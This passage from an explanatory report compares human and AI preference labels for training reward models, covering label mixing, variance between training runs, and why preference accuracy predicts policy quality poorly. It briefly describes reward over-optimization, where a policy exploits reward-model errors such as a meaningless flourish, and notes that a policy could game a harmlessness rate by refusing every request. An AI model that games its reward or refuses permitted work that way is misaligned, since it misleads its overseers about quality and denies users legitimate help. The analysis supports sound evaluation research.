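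In experiments with an earlier set of 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the small starting set did not improve the model. With checked pairs, the average benchmark score kept rising as the data grew. About 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million, were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. Models had labelled much of the public data, so the lack of improvement from unchecked pairs is consistent with a low AI ceiling. But those pairs also varied in the quality of their prompts and responses, so the labels may not be the only cause.

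A smaller experiment compared ways of filtering the data. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which Liu and colleagues say could be randomness in training. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points over language models alone.

The benefit of human labels also depended on how the annotators worked. Quick labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4, a gain only slightly larger than that from AI filtering in the other experiment. The score reached 72.1 when annotators also had notes on the task and the qualities to look for, and 74.2 when they could use search engines and language models as well, though they remained responsible for every final judgement.

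Driss and colleagues compared the two sources more directly. They trained small reward models on 45,000 human labels, 110,000 Gemini labels, or both sets together. Human labels alone gave the lowest test loss, despite being fewer than half as many. The combined set did better than the AI labels alone but no better than the human labels. One of the study's two test sets also consists of Arena votes, which gives the human training labels an advantage there because they come from the same source.

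This comparison measured loss, which can rank models differently from accuracy. Suppose two reward models each rank 70% of test pairs correctly (invented figures). If one always gives its choice a probability of 70%, its average loss is 0.61. If the other always gives 90%, its average loss is 0.76. A model trained on very consistent AI labels may become too confident about noisy human votes, which would make its loss worse even at the same accuracy.

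To show how the gap changes with dataset size, a study would need to train both reward models at several sizes, repeat each run and report the gap with a confidence interval at each size. Neither the Skywork experiments nor the main comparison by Driss and colleagues does this. The invented curves are therefore not a basis for predicting the size at which one method overtakes the other.

### Mixing scarce human labels with many AI labels

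Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that simply adding a few thousand human labels to a large AI-labelled set doesn't generally remove the AI labels' bias and may even reinforce it. The unweighted mixture that Driss and colleagues tested is consistent with this warning. So is the mixed reward model in the Google study, which produced a policy that did no better than one trained on human labels alone.

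If an AI labeller is wrong on 25% of pairs and people relabel a random 6% of all pairs, they correct only 1.5% of the dataset, which lowers the error rate from 25% to 23.5%.

#### Choosing which labels people check

RLTHF, Xu and colleagues' hybrid pipeline, uses a reward model's scores to find doubtful AI labels for people to check. It automatically reverses labels that the scores very strongly contradict, and people start with the most doubtful of the rest. For the next round, the pipeline repeats each human label four times in the training data and leaves out the AI labels with the weakest support.

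The table shows reward-model accuracy as the number of human labels grows. GPT-4o mini supplied the first labels. The pipeline used a random quarter of the data, but the percentages refer to the full dataset.

| Human labels added | Dialogue, full method | Dialogue, no repetition or omission | Summaries, full method | Summaries, no repetition or omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 75.0% | 74.7% | 74.7% |
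| 1% | 79.9% | 75.1% | 78.1% | 74.4% |
| 2% | 82.7% | 76.0% | 80.7% | 75.3% |
| 3% | 84.7% | 75.3% | 82.5% | 74.9% |
| 4% | 87.6% | 75.0% | 83.3% | 74.7% |
| 5% | 87.7% | 75.8% | 83.7% | 76.0% |

Without repetition and omission, the human labels made almost no difference, presumably because the remaining wrong AI labels outnumbered them. With GPT-4o as the first labeller, the full method raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6% on dialogue with 6% human labels, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on summaries with 7%. The choice of first labeller mattered less as humans corrected more labels. GPT-4o mini started 2.6 points behind GPT-4o on dialogue and 5.6 points behind on summaries, but with 10% human labels the two were within half a point of each other.

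At the prices in the Google study, the labels for the dialogue result would cost about $8,900, compared with $108,000 for labelling everything by hand. The full set has about 161,000 training pairs. The $8,900 would cover human labels for 6% of them, or roughly 9,700 pairs, and AI labels for a quarter of them.

Xu and colleagues measured these accuracies against human labels they had altered. They trained a reward model on the original labels, reversed the ones it disagreed with (25% for dialogue and 20% for summaries) and treated the result as the truth in all their experiments. The "human" corrections came from these stored labels, not from new annotators. Labels that already agree with one reward model are easier for another to learn, so an accuracy near 90% isn't comparable with the 79.3% in the Google study. Real annotators would also make random mistakes, especially as the method sends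 them the hard pairs.

Xu and colleagues then trained policies with DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the policies' answers with those of the fine-tuned starting model on about 4,000 test prompts.

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels after the reversals | 55.7% | 60.2% |
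| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |

The policies trained on GPT-4o's labels and on the original human labels were 1.8 and 0.2 points apart. Assuming independent results, the standard error of each difference is about 1.1 points, so neither is a clear lead for human labels. RLTHF led the altered human labels by 2.4 and 2.1 points, with p-values of about 0.03 and 0.05. The results support the claim that RLTHF matched full human labelling in this setting, but the evidence that it did better is weaker because those p-values ignore differences between training runs.

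#### Correcting the loss or the weights

Xia and colleagues correct the training loss instead of individual labels. Their first method, debiased DPO, also asks the AI to label the small human-labelled set, and uses both labels on those pairs to estimate the bias:

corrected loss = loss with AI labels on the large set − (loss with AI labels on the small set − loss with human labels on the small set)

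This resembles prediction-powered inference but corrects a training objective rather than a measured accuracy. If a different model wrote the responses in the small set, each pair also gets a weight that makes the small set resemble the large one. When the person and the AI agree on a pair, its terms in the bracket cancel. When they disagree, the bracket reduces to the difference in implied reward between the AI's choice and the person's, and subtracting it pushes the policy towards the person's choice.

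If the AI disagreed with people on 25% of 1,000 human-labelled pairs (invented figures), the whole correction would rest on 250 pairs. Unlike in ordinary DPO, the influence of these pairs on the policy doesn't weaken as it comes to agree with them, so a flexible model might overfit a very small set.

A second method estimates human preference probabilities directly, without the Bradley-Terry model. Xia and colleagues report that policies trained with either method performed nearly as well as one trained entirely on human labels in sentiment generation, summarization and single-turn dialogue. Their theory takes human preferences as the target, so it doesn't correct for human biases. In their survey, Liu, Shi and Sun note that many systems keep some human supervision to maintain quality.

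Driss and colleagues give every training pair its own weight. They train the reward model, calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on a trusted target set, adjust the weights and repeat. With learned weights, reward models trained only on AI labels came much closer to those trained only on human labels, and models trained on a mixture beat both. But the target sets contained 3,000 or 6,796 pairs, so a team with only AI labels couldn't use the method without first buying trusted labels.

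### One training run is not a method

A confidence interval from a test set applies to the two trained models, not to RLHF and RLAIF in general. Each training run uses a random seed, a number that sets random choices such as the order of the training pairs and the initial values of the reward model's scoring layer. Training on the same labels with a different seed gives a slightly different accuracy. The interval estimates how much the gap between these two models could change with more test pairs, but a developer choosing between RLHF and RLAIF will usually train new models.

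Let s be the standard deviation of a method's true accuracy across runs, and let k be the number of runs of each method. If both methods vary equally, the margin of error for the average gap is

1.96 × √(SE² + 2s²/k)

where SE is the standard error from the test set. In Table A, SE is 2.6 points. If s is 1.5 points (an invented value) and each method has one run, the result changes from 6.0 ± 5.1 to about 6.0 ± 6.6. The interval now runs from −0.6 to +12.6, so the lead is no longer significant as a statement about methods.

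#### How much reward models vary

The Skywork experiments give a rough idea of the size of s. Liu and colleagues trained reward models on three similar subsets of data, and the models' average benchmark scores differed by at most 0.6 points. For three models, that range suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.35 points, some of which comes from the data rather than the seed.

The RLTHF experiments give another estimate of how much accuracy varies between training runs. As a control, Xu and colleagues retrained their reward model for five rounds without adding human labels. Its accuracy ranged from 73.5% to 75.7% on dialogue and from 74.5% to 75.4% on summaries, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.3 points. The rounds are not pure repeats either, because the team reselected the training pairs each time.

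By these rough measures, 1.5 points is a cautious assumption. With 0.8 points instead, Table A's result would be 6.0 ± 5.6, which is still significant, but only just. Results could vary more with other models or smaller training sets, so a team should measure s for its own setup.

A test set of 200 pairs is too small to measure how much accuracy varies between training runs. If runs of one method were equally accurate, but any two of them disagreed about which response is better on 10% of the pairs, the choice of test pairs alone would give their measured accuracies a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The formula already includes the error from choosing test pairs, so adding this figure would count that error twice.

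#### How many runs are enough

The table gives the margin of error for the gap when s is 1.5 points and the models disagree as often as in Table A.

| Runs of each method | 200 test pairs | 2,000 test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±6.6 | ±4.5 |
| 3 | ±5.7 | ±2.9 |
| 5 | ±5.4 | ±2.5 |
| 10 | ±5.3 | ±2.1 |
| No variation between runs | ±5.1 | ±1.6 |

With 200 test pairs, three training runs of each method are a sensible minimum, and more runs help little because the size of the test set is the main limit on precision. With 2,000 pairs, variation between runs matters most, so a team that enlarges its test set tenfold but still trains each model once only reduces the margin of error from 6.6 to 4.5 points.

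The table treats s as known, but an estimate of s from only three runs of each method is unreliable. If runs were the only source of error, the multiplier would have to rise from 1.96 to 2.78. Using the same seeds for both methods can help, because some of the variation may then cancel in the gap. Driss and colleagues matched seeds when they compared weighted and unweighted training.

A fair comparison also requires the same rule for reporting both methods' runs. When s is 1.5, the best of three runs is on average about 1.3 points above the method's mean. Comparing RLAIF's best of three with a single RLHF run would therefore understate RLHF's lead by about that much on average.

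Showing that two methods are equally accurate takes the most runs. Suppose the standard deviation of accuracy between runs of the same method, s, is 1.5 points and the methods are in fact equal. Showing equivalence within three points with 80% power then takes at least five runs of each method, even with unlimited test pairs. With ten runs of each and 25% of pairs discordant, it takes about 4,200 test pairs. Showing the same equivalence between two particular models would take 2,380.

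## What preference accuracy leaves out

The reward model with the higher preference accuracy doesn't always train the better policy. When Lee and colleagues compared labelling prompts for summarization, the simplest prompt produced the more accurate reward model, but a detailed prompt that described what makes a good summary produced the better policy.

| | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
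| Labeller agreement | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Reward model's preference accuracy | 77.9% | 74.2% |
| Policy's win rate over the baseline | 63% | 67% |
| Head-to-head win rate | 41% | 59% |
| Head-to-head win rate, adjusted for length | 45% | 55% |

Preference accuracy is the only measure in the table that favours the simple prompt. Labeller agreement, which a researcher can measure before training, pointed to the better policy. Adjusting for length cuts that policy's lead almost in half but doesn't remove it.

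Overconfident labels might explain the lower accuracy. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had a much newer judge, Qwen 3 235B, rate four qualities of each response from 1 to 5. When the judge reasoned before rating, its agreement with the dataset's existing preferences fell from 76.7% to 73.5%, and in 88% of pairs it put all its probability on a single rating for every quality of both responses. PaLM 2's labels may have become similarly extreme, but that would not explain why the policy improved.

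The reversal comes from one pair of policies, so it shows that higher accuracy can go with a worse policy, but not how often this happens. Lee and colleagues warn against generalising from it. On a test set of 200, the accuracy gap of 3.7 points would be about seven pairs, too few to be significant if the models disagreed as often as in Table A.

### Correct rankings with scores too close together

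Preference accuracy records which response scores higher but not by how much, and the size of the difference matters in reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy very slowly. This happens when the responses the policy is likely to write all get nearly the same score.

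Suppose a policy answers the question about the wine stain in one of four ways (all numbers are invented).

| Response | Policy's probability | Score from model X | Score from model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20% | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| Fair | 30% | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Poor | 50% | 0.48 | 0.3 |
| Nonsense | Almost 0% | −1 | −1 |

Model X ranks all six pairs correctly, while model Y gets one wrong by scoring the poor answer above the fair one. The reward variance is the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's average score, weighted by how often the policy writes each response. It is about 0.00024 for X and 0.080 for Y, which is about 330 times as large.

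In the simplest kind of policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO and REINFORCE, each step changes a response's log-weight in proportion to

probability × (score − policy's average score)

For the good answer, this is 0.2 × (0.52 − 0.494) = 0.005 with X and 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.36) = 0.108 with Y. After one step of size one, the good answer's probability rises from 20% to 20.1% with X and to 22.6% with Y. The increase is about 18 times as large with Y, even though Y is the less accurate model.

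Almost all of X's score range separates ordinary answers from nonsense, which this policy doesn't write. Multiplying X's scores by 20 would speed up training, but it would also change their scale, and Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing variances.

Their main theorem gives a minimum time for the average reward to rise by a chosen amount. If nothing else changes, this minimum is proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum ten times longer. A second theorem shows that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. Its proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every response. The theorem shows only that such reward models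 exist, and doesn't show that training with accurate ones is usually slow.

A third theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. For example, Model X would have a high reward variance for a policy that wrote nonsense half the time, and training with Model X would quickly stop the nonsense.

#### The experiment with six reward models

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. In place of human preferences, they used a strong existing reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained five reward models, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy's own responses rather than from other models. They made a sixth by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order.

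| Training pairs from the policy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| None (squeezed true scores) | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The rank correlations in the paper imply that, after one pass through the training prompts, the 50% model raised the true reward most. The perfectly accurate model came fifth, ahead only of the model trained entirely on other models' responses. In the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward.

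The rise in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. With only six reward models, the usual approximate 95% intervals for these correlations are very wide, about 0.07 to 0.98 and −0.93 to 0.52. Accuracy on the policy's own responses has a rank correlation with the rise in true reward of 0.2 when the artificial sixth model is included and 0.6 when it is excluded. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship between accuracy and reward can change with the choice of reward models.

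### Test pairs unlike the policy's responses

The same table shows how much the source of the test responses can matter. The 0% model is 13 points more accurate than the 100% model on responses from other models, but seven points less accurate on the policy's own responses. Training with it also gave the worst results, so a test set made only from other models' responses would have ranked these two models in the wrong order.

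This concern applies to the accuracies in the Google study because its test responses came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's datasets, not the PaLM 2 policies. The human-trained reward models might have had a larger or smaller lead on PaLM 2's responses. A team can check this by sampling two responses per prompt from its own starting policy and having people label 200 pairs. Repeating the check on the finished policy would show whether the reward model had become less reliable during training.

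Overall accuracy also doesn't show how a model does on easy and hard pairs separately. In an invented example, two reward models each get 75% of 200 pairs right, and half of the pairs are easy. One gets 95 easy pairs and 55 hard ones right, while the other gets 80 and 70. The first might be more useful early in training, when the policy still writes some very bad answers. Later, when most of the policy's answers are decent, the second model's 15-point lead on hard pairs probably matters more.

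Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. A reward model's accuracy falls by the same amount whether it wrongly gives the higher score to a slightly clumsy answer or to advice to mix bleach with ammonia, which produces toxic gas.

### How training amplifies rare mistakes

A reward model's mistakes can have a growing effect on the policy during training, because training makes high-scoring responses more likely, including those scored too high by mistake. If this continues long enough, the reward can keep rising while true quality falls, which researchers call reward over-optimization or reward hacking.

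In the formula behind DPO, each response's starting probability is multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled, so a rare mistake can quickly become common. As an invented example, suppose one in 10,000 starting responses contains a meaningless flourish that adds half a point to its score, and all other responses score the same. With β at 0.05, the flourish multiplies a response's probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, before rescaling, and ends up in 69% of responses. With β at 0.1, it ends up in only 1.5%.

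A test set of 200 pairs contains 400 responses, so there is a 96% chance that none has the flourish. Two reward models could therefore have identical test results even if only one has this flaw. Real training usually stops well before the policy reaches the optimum, which limits the damage. But in Razin and colleagues' experiments, long training on an imperfect reward model made the true reward level off sooner and sometimes fall.

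Human evaluation can miss these effects as well. Lee and colleagues used a program to remove stray full stops and spaces from the ends of their summaries before evaluators saw them. This was reasonable because the symbols had no content, but the win rates are therefore for the cleaned-up summaries.

High reward variance can make over-optimization worse if the scores are inaccurate. Razin and colleagues also tested four public reward models on several starting policies. The model with the lowest score on RewardBench, an accuracy test for reward models, had the highest reward variance for every policy. It also produced the largest increases in its own reward, but these did not lead to higher true reward. A good reward model needs to give the policy's responses clearly different scores and rank them in roughly the right order.

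### How well accuracy predicts results

RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced a larger test, Preference Proxy Evaluations, with 18,593 prompts and 113,836 responses. The paper also compared test scores with the results of RLHF training. Among the top reward models of the time, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

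That finding concerns an old benchmark and a group of its top-scoring models, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is generally harmful. Developers may have tuned their models to the benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) suspect something similar in *RewardBench 2*, because scores on the old and new versions of the benchmark agreed less closely for outside models than for models they had trained themselves.

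#### Choosing the best of 16 responses

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished questions from real users. For most of them, the reward model must score the correct response higher than three incorrect ones, so random guessing scores 25%. This is harder than ranking one pair, because a model with an 80% chance of winning each of three independent comparisons would win all three only 51% of the time.

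Malik and colleagues compared reward models' RewardBench 2 scores with their results in best-of-n selection, in which a policy writes several responses and the reward model picks one. A fine-tuned Tülu 3 model wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven other tests, covering skills such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. Across 113 reward models, the RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result of the chosen responses.

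If the reward models were independent, the 95% interval for that correlation would be about 0.82 to 0.91. The real uncertainty is greater because many of the models were variations on the same recipe. This is still strong evidence that accuracy predicts performance when the reward model only chooses among finished responses.

A high correlation across very different models is less helpful for choosing between two similar ones. Suppose the benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure) and both measures are normally distributed. With a correlation of 0.87, a model five points ahead on the benchmark would have the better best-of-16 result about 73% of the time. With a two-point lead, this would fall to about 60%.

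#### Training with PPO

The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tülu 3 policy with PPO and averaged each policy's scores on nine tests. The starting policy averaged 54.1, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models gave worse policies, but extra accuracy made little difference above a fairly modest level. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 gave policies about as good as the DPO version. A plateau like this would fit the Google study, where reward models with different accuracies trained policies that people liked about equally.

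Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they were a poor match for the policy. The biggest drop came when the reward model had a different starting point from the policy, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of the fine-tuned Tülu 3 model, even though both descend from the same base model. Performance also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used for PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

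In the Google summarization experiment, only the reward model trained on AI labels started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy. This may have helped the RLAIF policy do well despite its reward model's lower accuracy, although no experiment has tested that. A difference in starting checkpoints can't explain the result on helpful dialogue, where both reward models started from the same one.

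#### Evidence from ActiveUltraFeedback

A newer example involves a reward model used as a labeller, the Llama 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2. It scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2, the highest result that Malik and colleagues list, while Melikidze and colleagues measured 74.4% for the Qwen judge they eventually chose. Yet in their early experiments, labels based on the Skywork model's scores produced significantly worse fine-tuned policies. They report this in one sentence without figures, so it is a useful warning but weak evidence of how large or common the problem is.

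In the paper's main experiments, Melikidze and colleagues created nine preference datasets from the same prompts by choosing response pairs in different ways, and also included the original dataset. They trained a reward model on each dataset and, separately, a policy with DPO. The table shows the gains over the starting model, in points, for four of the datasets.

| How the dataset pairs responses | Policy, average of four tests | Reward model on RewardBench 2 |
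|---|---|---|
| At random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Large Qwen model against small one | +13.7 | +10.0 |
| Largest plausible quality gap | +12.0 | +33.9 |

Of the ten datasets, the Qwen pairs produced the best policy but the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to a lack of variety, since every pair came from the same two models. The correlation between reward model gains and policy gains is about −0.08 across all the datasets but 0.75 without the Qwen pairs, so one unusual dataset can determine whether accuracy looks useful.

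These policies were not trained using the reward models in the table, so the experiment doesn't test whether more accurate reward models lead to better policies. It does show that a preference dataset can be good for DPO and bad for training a reward model. For a team that plans to use DPO, comparing reward models trained on human and AI labels is therefore not enough to choose between the labels.

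### Why accuracy is still worth reporting

Once a preference test set has labels, a researcher can measure the accuracy of any number of reward models on it without asking people for more judgements, and anyone with the same models and pairs should get almost the same result. Measuring a human win rate requires a trained policy, new responses and new ratings, and the Google study needed about 18,000 ratings. Accuracy also doesn't depend on the optimizer or the final policy checkpoint, so it measures more directly how the labels changed the reward model.

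There are also theoretical reasons to want accuracy. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n selection, where only the order of the scores matters. In their experiments, policies trained with more accurate reward models also usually reached a given level of true reward with less change, which leaves less room for over-optimization.

Preference accuracy is good for rejecting poor reward models, but much less reliable for choosing between two decent ones whose accuracies differ by only a few points, as is usual when comparing RLHF and RLAIF.

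### What to measure as well

Each of the measures below can reveal a problem that preference accuracy misses. The last column gives the approximate half-width of a 95% interval for one model or one head-to-head comparison, calculated from invented results on 200 prompts or pairs.

| Measure | What it can detect | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Human win rate, adjusted for length | A policy whose answers people like less, or like only because they are longer | 6.9 points at 50% |
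| Harmless rate | Harmful answers, even when the alternative is worse | 4.5 points at 88% |
| Factual correctness | Fluent answers with invented details | 4.2 points if 10% of answers contain an error |
| Calibration | Reward models that are too confident or not confident enough | 9.3 points at 90%, for a group of 40 pairs |
| Best-of-16 selection | Ranking mistakes among the policy's own responses | 6.8 points at 60% correct |

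The confidence interval for preference accuracy can't be used for any of these measures. It describes the uncertainty from choosing test pairs, while a win rate also varies with the prompts, the answers sampled from the policy and the people who rate them. When RLHF and RLAIF are tested on the same prompts, the interval for the gap between them should use paired results.

Of these measures, human win rate most directly measures which policy people prefer. The unadjusted and length-adjusted rates need separate intervals because the adjusted rate comes from a regression. Its interval can be much wider when the policies' answers differ greatly in length, since the data then contain few answers of equal length.

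Harmlessness needs an absolute measure because both responses in a preference pair may be harmful. A reward model gets such a pair right by choosing the less harmful response, but a policy should write neither. The harmless rate also needs a measure of helpfulness beside it, because a policy could score 100% by refusing every request.

Checking facts takes longer than asking for a preference, but it can catch problems such as the invented age in one of the Google study's RLHF summaries. Claims from the same answer can't be treated as independent, so the simplest approach is to record whether each answer contains any error. Researchers should also check where the labels came from. For the factuality questions in RewardBench 2, two language models judged each response, and Malik and colleagues kept only the labels on which both agreed. Such labels could favour a reward model trained on AI feedback.

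#### Calibration and reward variance

A calibrated reward model is right about 90% of the time on the pairs where it gives its preferred response a 90% probability. Suppose another model is right on only 28 of 40 such pairs, or 70%. The Wilson interval is 55% to 82%, which excludes 90%, so there is good evidence of overconfidence even in this small group. Mistakes in the reference labels can produce the same pattern, so a researcher should recheck the labels before concluding that the model is overconfident.

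RewardBench 2 includes 102 questions that have several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, with only small differences among the correct answers. Scores on these questions can vary a lot between training runs. When Melikidze and colleagues trained the same reward model with five random seeds, the standard deviation was 7.2 points on these questions, compared with 1.1 points for the overall score. A confidence interval based on a single run would not account for this variation.

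Best-of-n selection tests a reward model on the policy's own responses without any reinforcement learning. Two reward models can choose from the same 16 responses to each prompt, which makes the comparison paired. Model X from the earlier example would score perfectly on this test because it always ranks the good answer first, but a policy trained on it would still improve slowly. Detecting that problem requires measuring the reward variance, which needs no human labels. The researcher samples several responses to each prompt from the starting policy, scores them on a common scale and calculates the variance for each prompt. The confidence interval for the average variance should treat prompts, not responses, as the independent units.

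Each added measure is another chance to find a difference that isn't real, so a team should choose its main measure before seeing the results. The main measure for deciding which policy to release would normally be a human evaluation of the policies, with preference accuracy as a supporting result.
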